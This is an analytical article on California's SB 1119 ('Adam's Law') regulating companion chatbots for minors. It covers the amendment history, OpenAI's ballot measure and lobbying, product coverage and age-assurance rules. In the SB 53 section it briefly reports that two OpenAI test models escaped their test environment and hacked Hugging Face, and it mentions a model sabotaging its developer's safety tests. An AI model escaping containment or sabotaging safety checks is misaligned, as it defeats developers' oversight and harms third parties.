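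| Fines | Amount left blank | Up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation, $15,000 for an intentional one | Same as July | Senate privacy committee |
| Punitive damages | For families and prosecutors | For families and prosecutors | For neither | CalChamber's coalition, TechNet |
| Researchers' access to audit data | Yes | Yes | No | No request on record |
| Attorney General's yearly public report | From 2028 | From 2028 | None | No request on record |
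| Flattery | Ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies | Same | Ban on excessive praise out of proportion to the context | CalChamber's coalition, American Innovators Network |

An amendment that matches a group's request does not prove that the group won the change, since the amendments come without explanations and legislators do much of their bargaining in private. Some amendments do closely match what groups requested. CalChamber's coalition had asked the legislature to replace the sycophancy rule with a ban on specific conduct, and the legislature did roughly that. The exemption for smaller companies, however, goes well beyond the startups that American Innovators Network had described, since it can include a company with $400 million in revenue.

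Legislators most likely dropped the Attorney General's yearly report because of its cost. In May the Senate's appropriations staff had warned of "major costs annually" for the report and significant one-time costs for writing audit rules. Amendments removed both duties on August 17, four days after the bill cleared the Assembly's appropriations committee. The public will have to rely on the summaries that operators post of their own audits, and nobody will be responsible for comparing companies.

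The change to parental notice was one of the most important in the bill and is the hardest to explain, because none of the letters that the committees summarized had asked for it. Even TechNet, which disliked having two self-harm protocols, did not propose dropping the deadline.

### Two weeks in August

The table hides how much the bill swung back and forth at the end. The amendments of August 17 gave industry several things it wanted, including an end to yearly assessments and to punitive damages for prosecutors. But they also made the bill stricter than it had ever been. CalMatters' copies of the successive versions show that, for eleven days, SB 1119 would have required operators to:

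- ensure that a chatbot did not pose an unreasonable risk of covered harm to a minor, a general duty that went beyond any particular safeguard;
- keep every conversation with a child for as long as the chatbot was in use, and for ten years after that;
- review a child's conversations within 12 hours of learning of a death or serious self-harm, tell a parent if possible, and report it to local authorities and the Attorney General;
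- publish each audit report in full, apart from trade secrets and users' personal information;
- take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing emotional attachment to a child.

The August 28 amendments removed or weakened all five. They also ended punitive damages for families, gave smaller companies their exemption, postponed the first audits from July 2027 to January 2029, and named the bill Adam's Law.

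Not all of these cuts were bad for children. A company that kept every conversation a child had with a chatbot would hold very sensitive records, and a leak could do great harm. The enacted rule is more sensible because it covers only conversations that point to self-harm.

The narrowing of the duty to act after a death is a bigger loss. The enacted duty applies only when the operator knows of the death or self-harm. Under the August 17 text, it would also have applied when the operator had reason to know of the harm. The text gave the example of a child whose conversations showed a risk of self-harm and who then stopped using the account, which closely resembles what the Raines describe. The duty would have come too late to save Adam, but OpenAI would have had to review his conversations and contact his parents.

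Advocates who wanted to stop chatbots from acting as children's friends got part of what they asked for. In July, the privacy committee's staff had suggested that Padilla consider a clear ban on simulated intimacy, affection and friendship. The August 17 amendments added bans on simulated romance and on encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and both stayed in the bill. But the ban on emotional attachment was removed, so a chatbot may apparently still act as a child's friend, as long as it does not claim to have feelings or to understand the child because of a special relationship.

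Industry did not get everything it wanted either. Families can still sue, though only over some of the duties. The bill kept its time limits and the definition of psychological harm that CalChamber's coalition had called unworkable. The coalition did better on privacy, since operators may now use a child's information where they need it to provide the service, protect users or comply with the law.

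The Assembly had to suspend a deadline for floor amendments to make the changes on Friday, August 28. It passed the bill on Monday, August 31, by 69 to 4. That was about as soon as it could, because California's constitution requires a bill to be public in its final form for 72 hours before the vote. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the same day, again by 39 to 0, and Newsom signed the bill ten days later.

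## OpenAI's move from opposing state laws to supporting this one

OpenAI, the company the Raines are suing, endorsed SB 1119 on August 31, 2026, the day both houses passed it. A year earlier, it was arguing that AI regulation should be left to the federal government. OpenAI still wants a single national rule and seems to have decided that some state laws can help it get one, so the change looks smaller than the 180-degree shift that *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes.

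### Opposition in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI has preferred federal AI policies to state ones since at least 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. The company wrote that it supported the bill's goal but wanted federal policies "rather than state ones".

In August 2025, while the legislature was working on SB 53, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Newsom. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), he asked California to treat companies that comply with international and federal frameworks as complying with state law. Newsom signed SB 53 that September. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents.

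In a 2025 LinkedIn post about proposals in Congress to suspend state AI laws, Lehane also wrote, "We support the goal of a strong, national approach," according to Forlini. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had personally given tens of millions of dollars to Leading the Future, a political committee that opposed state AI laws. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that OpenAI also lobbied against AB 1064, the chatbot bill Newsom vetoed in October 2025.

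### The ballot measure

After the veto, Common Sense Media planned a ballot measure that would let California voters directly restrict children's use of AI. On December 5, 2025, a lawyer acting for OpenAI filed a rival measure, according to Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)*. Its main provisions closely matched SB 243, which was already law. CalMatters (2026) reported that each measure included a clause under which the one with more votes would prevail, so OpenAI's measure could have blocked the stricter one while changing very little.

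OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their measures on January 9, 2026, as the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media dropped its proposals to ban phones in schools and let families sue AI companies, according to a news report republished by MEXC. OpenAI planned to contribute at least $10 million. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the merged measure, but the measure was legally an amendment to OpenAI's December filing, so OpenAI controlled whether it went forward.

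The law firm Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk filed the full text as the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026). The measure would have required AI companies to estimate users' ages, assess risks to children every year, maintain a crisis protocol, offer parental controls and submit to outside audits, and it would have banned advertising targeted at children. The official title, in the Attorney General of California's *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Products, Including Chatbots* (2026), shows that it proposed an ordinary statute, not the constitutional amendment that CalMatters reported.

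### Why child-safety groups attacked it

The measure required companies to assess and reduce only the risks of "severe harm", which it defined as significant physical injury due to suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. Critics objected mainly to this definition. Two California groups, CITED and Tech Oversight California, said it left out mental and emotional distress, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*.

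The measure had separate but weak provisions on eating disorders and emotional dependence. The duty on eating disorders required only what was reasonable and consistent with the company's documented risks, which again meant risks of physical injury. The provision on dependence covered statements that would lead a child to believe the chatbot was human. Read literally, it would not have applied to a chatbot that admitted to being an AI while encouraging a child to keep secrets from her parents.

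The next complaint was about enforcement. Only the Attorney General could enforce the new duties, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for willful misconduct or false information. Families could not sue over those duties, though they could still bring individual claims for actual harm under other state laws, as the Raines have done. The measure also barred anyone from using a violation as the basis for a claim under California's unfair competition law.

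John Bennett of CITED told LAist that the measure would be hard to correct if it passed, because any amendment would need two-thirds of each house. AB 1064 and SB 1119 both passed by more than two-thirds, so that worry was partly misplaced. The requirement that amendments further the measure's purposes was a more serious obstacle. Only the Attorney General could enforce the measure, so a company could have argued in court that an amendment letting families sue was inconsistent with its purposes.

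The measure said that nothing in it required companies to decrypt users' content. This provision limited only what the measure itself required, and it did not prevent a court from ordering disclosure under other law. Decrypt's *Coalition Urges OpenAI to Scrap AI Ballot Measure Over Child Safety Concerns* reports that Adam Billen of Encode AI, an advocacy group, read the provision as an attempt to keep dead children's chat logs out of court, but that criticism went too far.

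Many groups also objected to how the measure was made. Bennett complained that Common Sense Media had negotiated alone with OpenAI, leaving out advocates who had worked with it on earlier bills. The encyclopedia article *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition* cites reporting that early emails asking child-safety groups for support did not disclose the involvement of OpenAI, a company the measure would regulate.

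### How OpenAI halted it

The Attorney General cleared the measure for signature gathering on February 10, 2026. Two days later, Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, and Encode AI welcomed OpenAI's decision not to proceed. According to the encyclopedia article, Common Sense Media had met with opponents that month, and the measure's backers then turned to the legislature.

OpenAI had paused the campaign but not withdrawn the measure. In mid-March, more than two dozen organizations asked OpenAI to withdraw it. One of them, the privacy group EPIC (2026), quoted their letter: "A company with this record does not get to write the rules." Billen told Decrypt that OpenAI was using the measure and the $10 million in its campaign committee to threaten legislators who were working on a bill. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Decrypt.

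The ballot measure was a plausible threat in March. To reach the November ballot, it needed 546,651 valid signatures, verified by June 25. It could therefore have influenced the early drafts of SB 1119, but by August, when the legislature made most of its changes, OpenAI could no longer use it as a threat for 2026.

### The measure and the enacted law

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 1119 as building on the measure's framework. Comparing the measure with the chaptered text on GovBuddy shows how much the legislature kept. The crisis protocol begins in almost the same words, as does the ban on asking children for gifts to maintain the relationship. The larger differences are these:

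| Subject | Ballot measure | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Harms a company must assess | Physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence | Physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, privacy intrusion and unlawful discrimination |
| Romantic role-play | Restricted if sexually explicit or if it materially interfered with real relationships | Measures against any simulated romantic interest |
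| Memory and time limits | Parents could set them | Memory off, with limits of one hour a session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes them |
| Sale of children's data | Allowed with a parent's consent | Banned |
| Notice to a linked parent | Default for a material risk of severe harm, unless against the child's interests | For imminent suicide or self-harm, unless the operator offers a crisis line instead; also, if practicable, once the operator knows of a death or serious self-harm |
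| Risk assessment | Every year | Before release of a new or substantially modified chatbot |
| Outside audit | Every year, with the report sent to the Attorney General | Every two years from 2029, with the report available to the Attorney General for cause |
| Maximum civil penalties | $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 if willful | $5,000 per child for a negligent violation, or $15,000 if intentional |
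| Lawsuits by families | None over the new duties | Allowed over some duties |

The law is much stronger than the measure on harms, default settings and enforcement, the areas critics had focused on. The measure was stronger on oversight and on warning parents before a child comes to harm. It also provided for a yearly public report by the Attorney General and for researchers' access to audit data, both of which the legislature later cut from SB 1119. However, the measure's audits could not have started until the Attorney General issued rules, and it set no deadline for issuing them.

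The row on parental notice helps in judging who wanted that duty narrowed in August. OpenAI had accepted notice by default in January and was already sending such alerts, so a company with no alert system would have had more to gain from the change. OpenAI could still have wanted it, because the July draft required notice for a much wider range of harms than the measure did.

### The talks over SB 1119

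Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, worked on SB 1119 with its three authors. A source familiar with the talks told Forlini that there were "moments of intense negotiation" but could not disclose which points were the most contentious.

OpenAI described its role as educating policymakers about how current models work. It told them that ChatGPT, unlike social media, has no continuous scroll, and that the company's data showed most teenagers using it for specific projects. Those points would support an argument against strict time limits, but the law kept the limits.

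An OpenAI spokesperson said that Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic, whose service is for adults, were "equally involved". OpenAI has an interest in saying so, since the claim plays down its influence on a bill that its own product prompted. None of this shows who obtained which amendment.

OpenAI endorsed the bill after its wording was final. In a letter urging Newsom to support it, O'Leary praised protections that apply automatically to teenagers and said the law would preserve access to tools "like ChatGPT for Teens". She also wrote that further study during implementation would offer chances to "improve key provisions", which suggests that OpenAI regards parts of the law as unfinished.

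### SB 53 and "reverse federalism"

Ten days before that endorsement, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, the law it had resisted in 2025. In late July, two models it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident although SB 53 did not require it to.

*OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for serious incidents and protect against them throughout development. OpenAI proposed defining such incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face hack but not, for example, a model that sabotaged its own developer's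 safety tests.

On September 9, OpenAI announced support for four California bills, including SB 1119, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. The other three concerned independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors and screening against biological threats. OpenAI was also asking Congress for mandatory national rules, including testing before release and incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

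Lehane calls the strategy "reverse federalism," in which states pass compatible laws that then become the basis for a national one. This would be a different way to get the single standard OpenAI has wanted since 2024. Meanwhile, political committees backed by Brockman and the investment firm a16z were still spending heavily to have a national framework override state rules, according to *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026). The two efforts conflict less than they seem to, because a company can support state laws as a model for Congress and still want Congress to replace them.

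### Why OpenAI changed course

The lawsuits probably explain why OpenAI began with children's safety. It introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued and filed its first ballot measure within four months. By March 2026, at least seven families had sued over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations, according to EPIC. Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) reports that a coalition of states subpoenaed the company in June. The measure's limits on lawsuits also suggest that OpenAI was worried about liability. But that worry explains what OpenAI did in January better than its endorsement of Adam's Law in August, because the law lets families sue and preserves their claims under other laws. The endorsement may have improved OpenAI's reputation, but it did not end the existing cases.

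Some critics think OpenAI supports the law to burden smaller rivals. Nair (2026), in *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills*, argues that OpenAI is using state mandates to build a federal system that favors established companies. Audits and risk assessments cost small companies proportionately more. But Nair also reports that the national rules OpenAI wants would exempt startups and models that anyone can download, which seems inconsistent with trying to keep them out of the market. Adam's Law also exempts smaller companies from its audits for several years. The ballot measure had no such exemption, and OpenAI endorsed the law after the legislature had added one. OpenAI's better-documented advantage is that it already had linked accounts and alerts for parents, which some competitors of any size would have to build.

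OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53 is the best evidence that its view really changed, because the new duties it asked for would apply to itself. It made the request after an embarrassing incident, but a company that cared only about avoiding regulation could have fixed its own security without asking for a stricter law. Its view of who should regulate AI changed less. Its 2024 letter had already supported the aims of a state safety bill while asking for federal rules.

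Stan argues that the constant in OpenAI's position is "who holds the pen", and there is strong evidence that the company prefers rules it helped to shape. It backed the measure that SB 1119 was built on, took part in the talks and endorsed the result. But Common Sense Media says it wrote that measure, so the shared wording does not show which parts came from OpenAI. OpenAI also accepted time limits, larger penalties and lawsuits by families, none of which were in its own proposal. The most likely explanation is that it expected California to regulate chatbots with or without its help, and preferred a law it could accept to another bill like AB 1064.

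## Which products are covered: ChatGPT, Character.AI, Claude, Pinterest and others

OpenAI expected Adam's Law to apply to ChatGPT when it endorsed the bill. It is less clear whether the law covers a shopping assistant or a talking game character. Coverage matters more than it did under SB 243, which requires a few notices, a suicide protocol and a yearly report. From January 1, 2027, Adam's Law may also require the operator of a borderline product to check the age of every user in California.

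### The definition, element by element

Adam's Law borrows its definition of a companion chatbot from SB 243, which LegiScan reproduces. The definition has four elements:

- The system is artificial intelligence, meaning that it infers from what it receives how to produce an output. A menu of fixed answers to fixed questions would probably fail here.
- It has a natural language interface, so people type or speak to it in ordinary words.
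- Its responses are adaptive and human-like.
- It is capable of meeting a user's social needs, including by having human-like features and "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions".

Most chatbots built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, easily meet the first three. The fourth is more difficult because the statute doesn't define social needs, though the term presumably includes company, affection and having someone to confide in. The test depends on what a system can do, so its marketing doesn't matter. Eichen and Leong explain that a general assistant can qualify if it can recall a user's past interactions and meet social needs when the user prompts it to.

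Their reading treats memory as a requirement. The definition could also be read more broadly, because "including" usually introduces examples, and a chatbot that remembers nothing from one day to the next can still be a companion to a lonely teenager. On either reading, an operator should not be able to escape the law by switching off memory that the system is capable of using. Adam's Law requires operators to turn memory off by default for children, so if doing that took a chatbot outside the definition, an operator would escape the law by complying with it. The operator of a chatbot built without any memory has a better argument that the law doesn't apply.

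### What the law excludes

With a definition this broad, the exclusions decide many cases. Three come from SB 243:

- a bot whose only use is customer service, a business's own operations, productivity and analysis tied to source material, internal research or technical help;
- a video game character that can talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct;
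- a stand-alone voice assistant, such as a smart speaker, that neither keeps up a relationship nor tends to provoke an emotional response.

Adam's Law adds two more exceptions, according to the chaptered text on GovBuddy. One is for colleges that offer a chatbot only for use in educational settings. The other is for chatbots that an organization offers only to employees, contractors or other personnel for use at work.

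These exclusions are narrower than short summaries suggest. A smart speaker that remembers a child's bad day and asks about it the next morning would not qualify for the third exclusion. An assistant on a phone doesn't qualify either, because a phone is not a stand-alone speaker. Under the college exclusion, a university with 17-year-old freshmen is not an operator, but the exclusion does not cover high schools, so a school district that gives 15-year-olds a chatbot may be one. The law applies to a product outside these exclusions only if it meets the definition.

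The two new exclusions do not change the older law, SB 243, because they appear in Adam's Law's definition of an operator. A college chatbot that counts as a companion will still need the suicide protocol that SB 243 requires.

### Who the operator is

A company that makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California is an operator, regardless of where it is based. Its size matters only under the audit rules.

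Many apps run on a model that another company supplies. If a startup sells a homework tutor to teenagers and pays OpenAI or Google for the underlying model, the startup is clearly an operator, since it makes the tutor available to the teenagers. The supplier's status is contestable, but it is probably not an operator, because it provides a model to a business rather than a chatbot to a user. The law's duties also support this reading. The daily time limit, for example, applies to chatbots "under the operator's control", and only the startup controls its users' accounts and settings.

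This leaves the startup responsible for replies from a model it didn't train. It can filter the replies, give the model instructions and test the results, and it can change suppliers if the model keeps producing flirtatious replies to 14-year-olds. The law requires reasonable measures, and that standard should take into account a small company's limited control over another company's model. If the supplier's own branded assistant appears inside another company's app, both companies may be operators.

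A company that runs a chatbot for a university might still be an operator itself, because the college exclusion names only the institution. The workplace exclusion applies to any "entity", which could include the company that supplies the software. The June draft had excluded only an "employer", according to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

SB 243 defined an operator as someone who makes a companion chatbot platform available. Adam's Law drops the word "platform", perhaps without much thought. Read literally, the new definition might include a hobbyist who publishes a character on a site such as Character.AI, where users create chatbots for others to talk to. A court would probably reject that reading, since the hobbyist cannot check anyone's age or set a time limit.

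### Services that exclude children

An operator that keeps out everyone under 18 will have only two duties. Starting January 1, 2027, it must determine users' ages, and starting July 1 it must publish a general description of how it does so and keep that description accurate. Public prosecutors can seek penalties if it fails to do either. It will not need a risk assessment, parental controls, a children's crisis protocol or an audit.

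The exemption applies only once the operator has determined users' ages as the law prescribes. Stating in the terms of service that users must be 18 will not be enough, and Eichen and Leong note that the state's proposed regulations expressly reject this method. An operator that relied on it would violate the duty to check ages. The operator might also be subject to the law's other duties, because a prosecutor could argue that it was in practice allowing children to use the chatbot.

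If a child gets past a proper age check, perhaps by using a parent's phone, the operator probably does not "allow" child users and so owes that child nothing further under Adam's Law. The child would have only the protections that SB 243 gives users of any age.

Some companies will want to exclude children, because they need the age check either way and excluding children saves them the cost of meeting the law's other requirements. Adam's Law therefore still puts some pressure on companies to shut minors out, which was Newsom's objection to AB 1064. The pressure is milder, though, and a company that wants teenage customers now has a lawful way to serve them.

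### The definition applied to products

| Product | Companion chatbot? | How clear is the answer? | What the operator will owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Clear | All the duties |
| Character.AI's open-ended chats | Yes | Clear | The two duties, while it excludes children |
| Character.AI's features for teenagers | Only if the characters converse | Contestable | Nothing, or all the duties |
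| Claude | Almost certainly | Fairly clear | The two duties |
| Meta's chatbots and Google's Gemini | Yes | Clear | All the duties |
| Game character with scripted lines | No | Clear | Nothing |
| Game character that talks freely | Probably, if it remembers the player | Contestable | All the duties, if children play |
| Hotel concierge that remembers guests | Probably not, if it keeps to travel | Contestable | Nothing, if the exclusion applies |
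| Pinterest Assistant | Uncertain | Contestable | The two duties at most |

**ChatGPT.** The privacy committee's staff wrote that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini "can also be companion chatbots". They noted that many of these systems speak in the first person, use emotional language and recall earlier chats, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said ChatGPT could "act like a friend". The exclusion for productivity tools does not exempt ChatGPT, because people also use it for other things, as Adam Raine did when he started using it for schoolwork and later confided in it.

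**Character.AI** is the easiest case because the service exists for talking to invented personalities. Some are video game heroes and others imitate celebrities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025). The heroes do not qualify for the game exclusion because they are not features of a game. On October 29, 2025, after several lawsuits, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25. Until then, it would limit those chats to two hours a day and then lower the limit, Fortune (2025) reported. The company also announced its own age-checking system.

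That ban came more than ten months before Newsom signed Adam's Law, so it was not a response to it. But it puts the company's main product under the lighter rules if the age check meets the state's standard. It is harder to judge whether what Character.AI offers teenagers instead counts as a companion. The company said it was working on ways for them to make videos, stories and streams with its characters. A tool that turns a teenager's idea into a video is not a companion, but a story may well be one, whatever the company calls it, if the character answers the teenager, remembers her and picks up the next day where they stopped.

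**Claude.** Anthropic's assistant holds open-ended conversations much as ChatGPT does, so the same reasoning should apply. But Anthropic does not allow users under 18, so it will owe only the two duties. This exemption is open to any company that excludes children. Forlini overstates it in reporting that Anthropic was "able to negotiate out of having to abide by the bill" because of its age limit. The committee's summary of the June draft does not mention the exemption, so legislators apparently added it in August, which is consistent with Forlini's account of the talks. If another company builds an app for teenagers on Anthropic's model, that company will be the app's operator and will owe all the duties.

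**Meta and Google** let teenagers use their chatbots, so all the law's duties will apply to both. They had added some protections for teenagers before the law passed. According to the committee, Meta introduced parental controls for its chatbots on Facebook and Instagram, including summaries of chats, restrictions on sensitive topics, limits on which kinds of chatbot a teenager can use and daily time limits. Google enforced stronger content rules for teenagers using Gemini and added lessons on responsible use for new accounts.

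The new law will require more of them, particularly in limiting how long children use their chatbots. The default two-hour daily limit covers all the companion chatbots an operator controls. A teenager who spends an hour with one of Meta's chatbots on Instagram will have an hour left for Meta's other companion chatbots, including those on Facebook. Meta will have to add up a child's use across its apps, which may not be simple.

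Little is on record about what Meta or Google thinks of the enacted law. Forlini reports that each company in the negotiations had its own "key points" but doesn't say what Meta's or Google's were.

A video game character with only recorded lines is not a companion chatbot, but one that runs on a language model might be. The law's exclusion for game characters applies only if the character *cannot* discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation about anything outside the game. Developers can instruct a model to avoid those subjects, but a determined 13-year-old will often find a way around the instruction. If "cannot" means "never under any prompting", few characters that run on language models will qualify for the exclusion. A court might accept sensible restrictions instead, though the text doesn't include that standard. A game whose plot deals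 with depression would have trouble using the exclusion because its characters would have to discuss mental health to tell the story. A character that forgets the player between sessions may not meet the definition of a companion chatbot, and so may not need the exclusion.

*New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* (VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter, 2025), an article about SB 243 by three Crowell & Moring lawyers, describes an imaginary hotel with a chatty concierge bot. The bot books rooms, recommends things to do, remembers returning guests and asks about their previous stays. The article, written shortly before SB 243 became law, argues that the bot's friendly manner and memory could amount to meeting a guest's social needs, and that the customer service exclusion might not apply because it is limited to bots used "only" for that purpose.

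They are right about the wording, but the risk to a hotel seems small if the bot keeps to travel. Asking how a guest liked the pool is ordinary customer service, and human receptionists also do it to sell rooms. The risk is greater if the bot will also talk with guests about personal matters such as a divorce. VonCannon and colleagues suggest either limiting what a bot can do or documenting that its primary purpose is customer service. Limiting it is much safer, because a bot whose primary purpose is customer service can still have other uses, and the exclusion allows none. It is also cheaper than complying with Adam's Law, which would require the hotel to check guests' ages or treat every guest as a child.

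The article's other examples include financial coaches, wellness bots and "study buddies" that encourage students and keep up a conversation with them. Study buddies are now the most important of these because so many of their users are children. One that remembers a student and offers emotional support probably counts as a companion chatbot, and a company that sells it to high school students can't respond by excluding minors.

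**Shopping assistants.** VonCannon and colleagues think an assistant that remembers a shopper's preferences and talks with her over several sessions might qualify if the exchange feels like a relationship. Most current shopping assistants probably do not, for the same reason as the hotel bot. But helping someone browse for ideas is less obviously customer service than booking a room, and an assistant that will discuss why the shopper wants to redecorate after a breakup comes closer to qualifying.

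### Pinterest's response

Pinterest, which has such an assistant, endorsed the law on September 10, the day Newsom signed it. Its chief executive, Bill Ready, called Adam's Law "a smart step" and said companies building companion chatbots, "including in widely used social media platforms", needed clear guardrails, according to *Pinterest rules out companion AI as California enacts Adam's Law* (Rijo, 2026). Pinterest said it does not build AI to mimic human relationships or to keep young people emotionally attached to a machine. It added that Pinterest Assistant, which it began introducing in late 2025, is only for adults and is designed to redirect harmful conversations.

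Pinterest describes companion chatbots as products built to simulate friendship, romance or emotional dependence. The law's definition is broader because it depends on what a product is capable of, so Pinterest's intentions don't settle whether its assistant qualifies. The assistant's age limit helps Pinterest more, because an operator that admits only adults has just the two duties. But if the assistant is a companion chatbot, Pinterest would have to enforce that limit with a proper age check, and many teenagers use the rest of its service.

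The law exempts an operator that does not allow "child users", but it does not define whether that means users of the chatbot or of the whole service. The sensible reading is users of the chatbot, and the section on published descriptions supports it by referring to operators that prohibit children "from accessing a companion chatbot". On that reading, Pinterest can allow teenagers on its image boards and still have the lighter duties for its assistant. Character.AI would need the same reading to have the lighter duties while keeping teenagers on its site without open-ended chats.

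Pinterest also has Ask Pinterest, an app launched in June 2026 that helps shoppers find things (Hutchinson, *Pinterest launches AI-powered ad and shopping tools*, 2026). If that app counts as a companion chatbot and admits teenagers, limiting Pinterest Assistant to adults will not keep Ask Pinterest outside the law.

There is little record of Pinterest acting in response to the law. The September statement announced no product change, and Rijo points out that none of the restrictions it listed was new. On November 26, Pinterest published a guide to its parental controls for teenagers, but did not present it as a response to Adam's Law. The endorsement fits Ready's earlier positions. In March he had called for a ban on social media for users under 16, with accountability for phone operating systems as well as apps, CTV News reported. Pinterest also had little to lose by endorsing the law,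 which will cost it very little and will cost Meta, its competitor for teenagers' attention, much more.

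## Checking every user's age or treating every user as a child

Section 21811 of Adam's Law requires an operator either to determine each user's age or to give every user the protections meant for children. An operator that keeps children out has to check ages. For other operators, the choice affects how much adults must reveal about themselves and how much of the product they lose.

### The age signal

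An operator that checks ages must start with the age signal, which is an age bracket supplied by the operating system or the app store. Under the Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), whoever sets up a phone or computer will enter the main user's birth date or age. The operating system converts that into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 or over. When someone downloads and opens an app, the developer must request the signal. The developer then counts as knowing the user's age range, even if it ignores the signal.

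Nobody checks the age entered at account setup. AB 1043 only requires the account holder to "indicate" an age, according to *FAQ Digital Age Assurance Act* (2025), whereas Utah's law requires app stores to verify it. AB 1043 assumes that an adult sets up the account, but a 15-year-old with a new phone can enter her mother's birth date, and every app she opens will then receive the adult age bracket.

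The operator must usually accept that bracket. A law that amended the act before it took effect, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), makes the signal the primary indicator of age unless the developer has its own "clear and convincing information" that the signal is wrong. The text's examples are ages that an account holder has given the company, such as when a parent sets up a child's profile. It is unclear whether a child's own words in a chat would count. Months of messages about ninth-grade homework would be harder to dismiss than a single "I'm 14", which could be a joke or a line from a story.

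### Why the signal stops at apps

AB 1856 nearly extended the signal to the web. An April 2026 analysis by the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 1856*, described parallel requirements for browser providers and website operators. The legislature dropped them, which relieved EFF (2026), a digital rights group that considers the whole system dangerous.

The enacted version still affects some websites. If a developer learns about a user's age from a signal in its app, it is treated as knowing the same thing on its own website, so a teenager can't avoid the children's protections by logging in to the same account on a laptop. But the developer gets no signal about a person who has only used the website. Her browser may receive one, but it isn't allowed to share the signal with other companies for purposes the act does not require.

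The act also exempts operating systems that anyone may copy and modify, which should include most versions of Linux. For devices set up before 2027, operating system providers have until July 1, 2027 to ask for an age. Section 21811 starts to apply six months earlier, so at first operators will receive no age signal for many existing customers, and an operator that checks ages would have to ask them for other evidence of age.

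Until July, operators can easily avoid checking ages by choosing to treat every user as a child, since on the more natural reading the child protections don't exist until then. Section 21811 doesn't prevent them from switching to age checks later.

### When there is no signal

If the signal doesn't establish a user's age, the operator must use the standard in SB 976, California's 2024 social media law. That law restricts addictive feeds and some notifications unless a platform knows or has "reasonably determined" that the user is not a minor, or a parent consents. The Attorney General has proposed regulations explaining what counts as a reasonable determination.

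The regulations are not final. The state published them for comment on May 15, 2026, and was still reviewing the comments in late November, according to the California Department of Justice's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026). The Office of Administrative Law then has 30 working days to review the regulations, so meeting the January 1 deadline for adopting them would take an unusually quick review. If they are late, operators will have to work out for themselves what "reasonably determined" means.

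The draft, California Department of Justice's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act Regulations*, gives examples of acceptable methods:

- estimating age from a face, a voice or the way a person moves;
- inferring it from behavior and other data about the user;
- a cryptographic proof that confirms whether someone is a minor and reveals nothing else;
- a government identity document, provided the operator also offers another method;
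- any method that meets an international standard for age assurance.

The draft rejects self-declared age, age limits in terms of service, and payment methods that minors can use. The California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons* explains that minors can easily claim to be adults and that studies have found such claims inaccurate. Millions of children under 13 use services whose terms require users to be at least 13.

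That reasoning also applies to a teenager who lies while setting up a phone. But the draft treats an age signal as actual knowledge, so California would accept a false birth date entered during phone setup and reject the same date entered on a website. This difference makes some sense for young children, because their parents usually set up their devices before the children have any reason to lie, but much less for a 16-year-old who buys her own phone.

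An inconclusive check would not be enough to treat someone as an adult. Users could appeal, and operators would have to delete the data once they no longer needed it for compliance. The Attorney General decided against setting minimum accuracy rates because the technology is changing quickly. Instead, platforms would publish reports that include their error rates. Chatbot operators may not have to publish these reports, because Adam's Law borrows only SB 976's age determination and has its own publication duty, which calls for a "high-level description".

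SB 976 only separates users under 18 from adults, but some of the rules in Adam's Law also change at 16. An operator that estimates a web user to be a child still won't know whether she is 13 or 17. The safe course is to apply the rules for younger children until it has better evidence.

### What protecting everyone involves

An operator that doesn't check ages must give all its users the crisis response protocol, the default settings, the limits on what a chatbot may say to a child, and the restrictions on advertising and data. If it has actual knowledge that a user is not a child, it may change the default settings for that user but nothing else. A 40-year-old who has proved her age could have longer sessions, but the operator would still have to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from flirting with her, so a company that sells romantic companions can't realistically choose to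 treat every user as a child.

The law is unclear about whether an operator that treats every user as a child must also complete the risk assessment, publish the child safety policy and undergo the outside audit. According to the chaptered text on GovBuddy, most of the chapter applies only to an operator that "allows child users once age has been determined". An operator that treats every user as a child hasn't determined anyone's age, so it could argue that it has to provide only the protections listed in section 21811, which include none of these three requirements.

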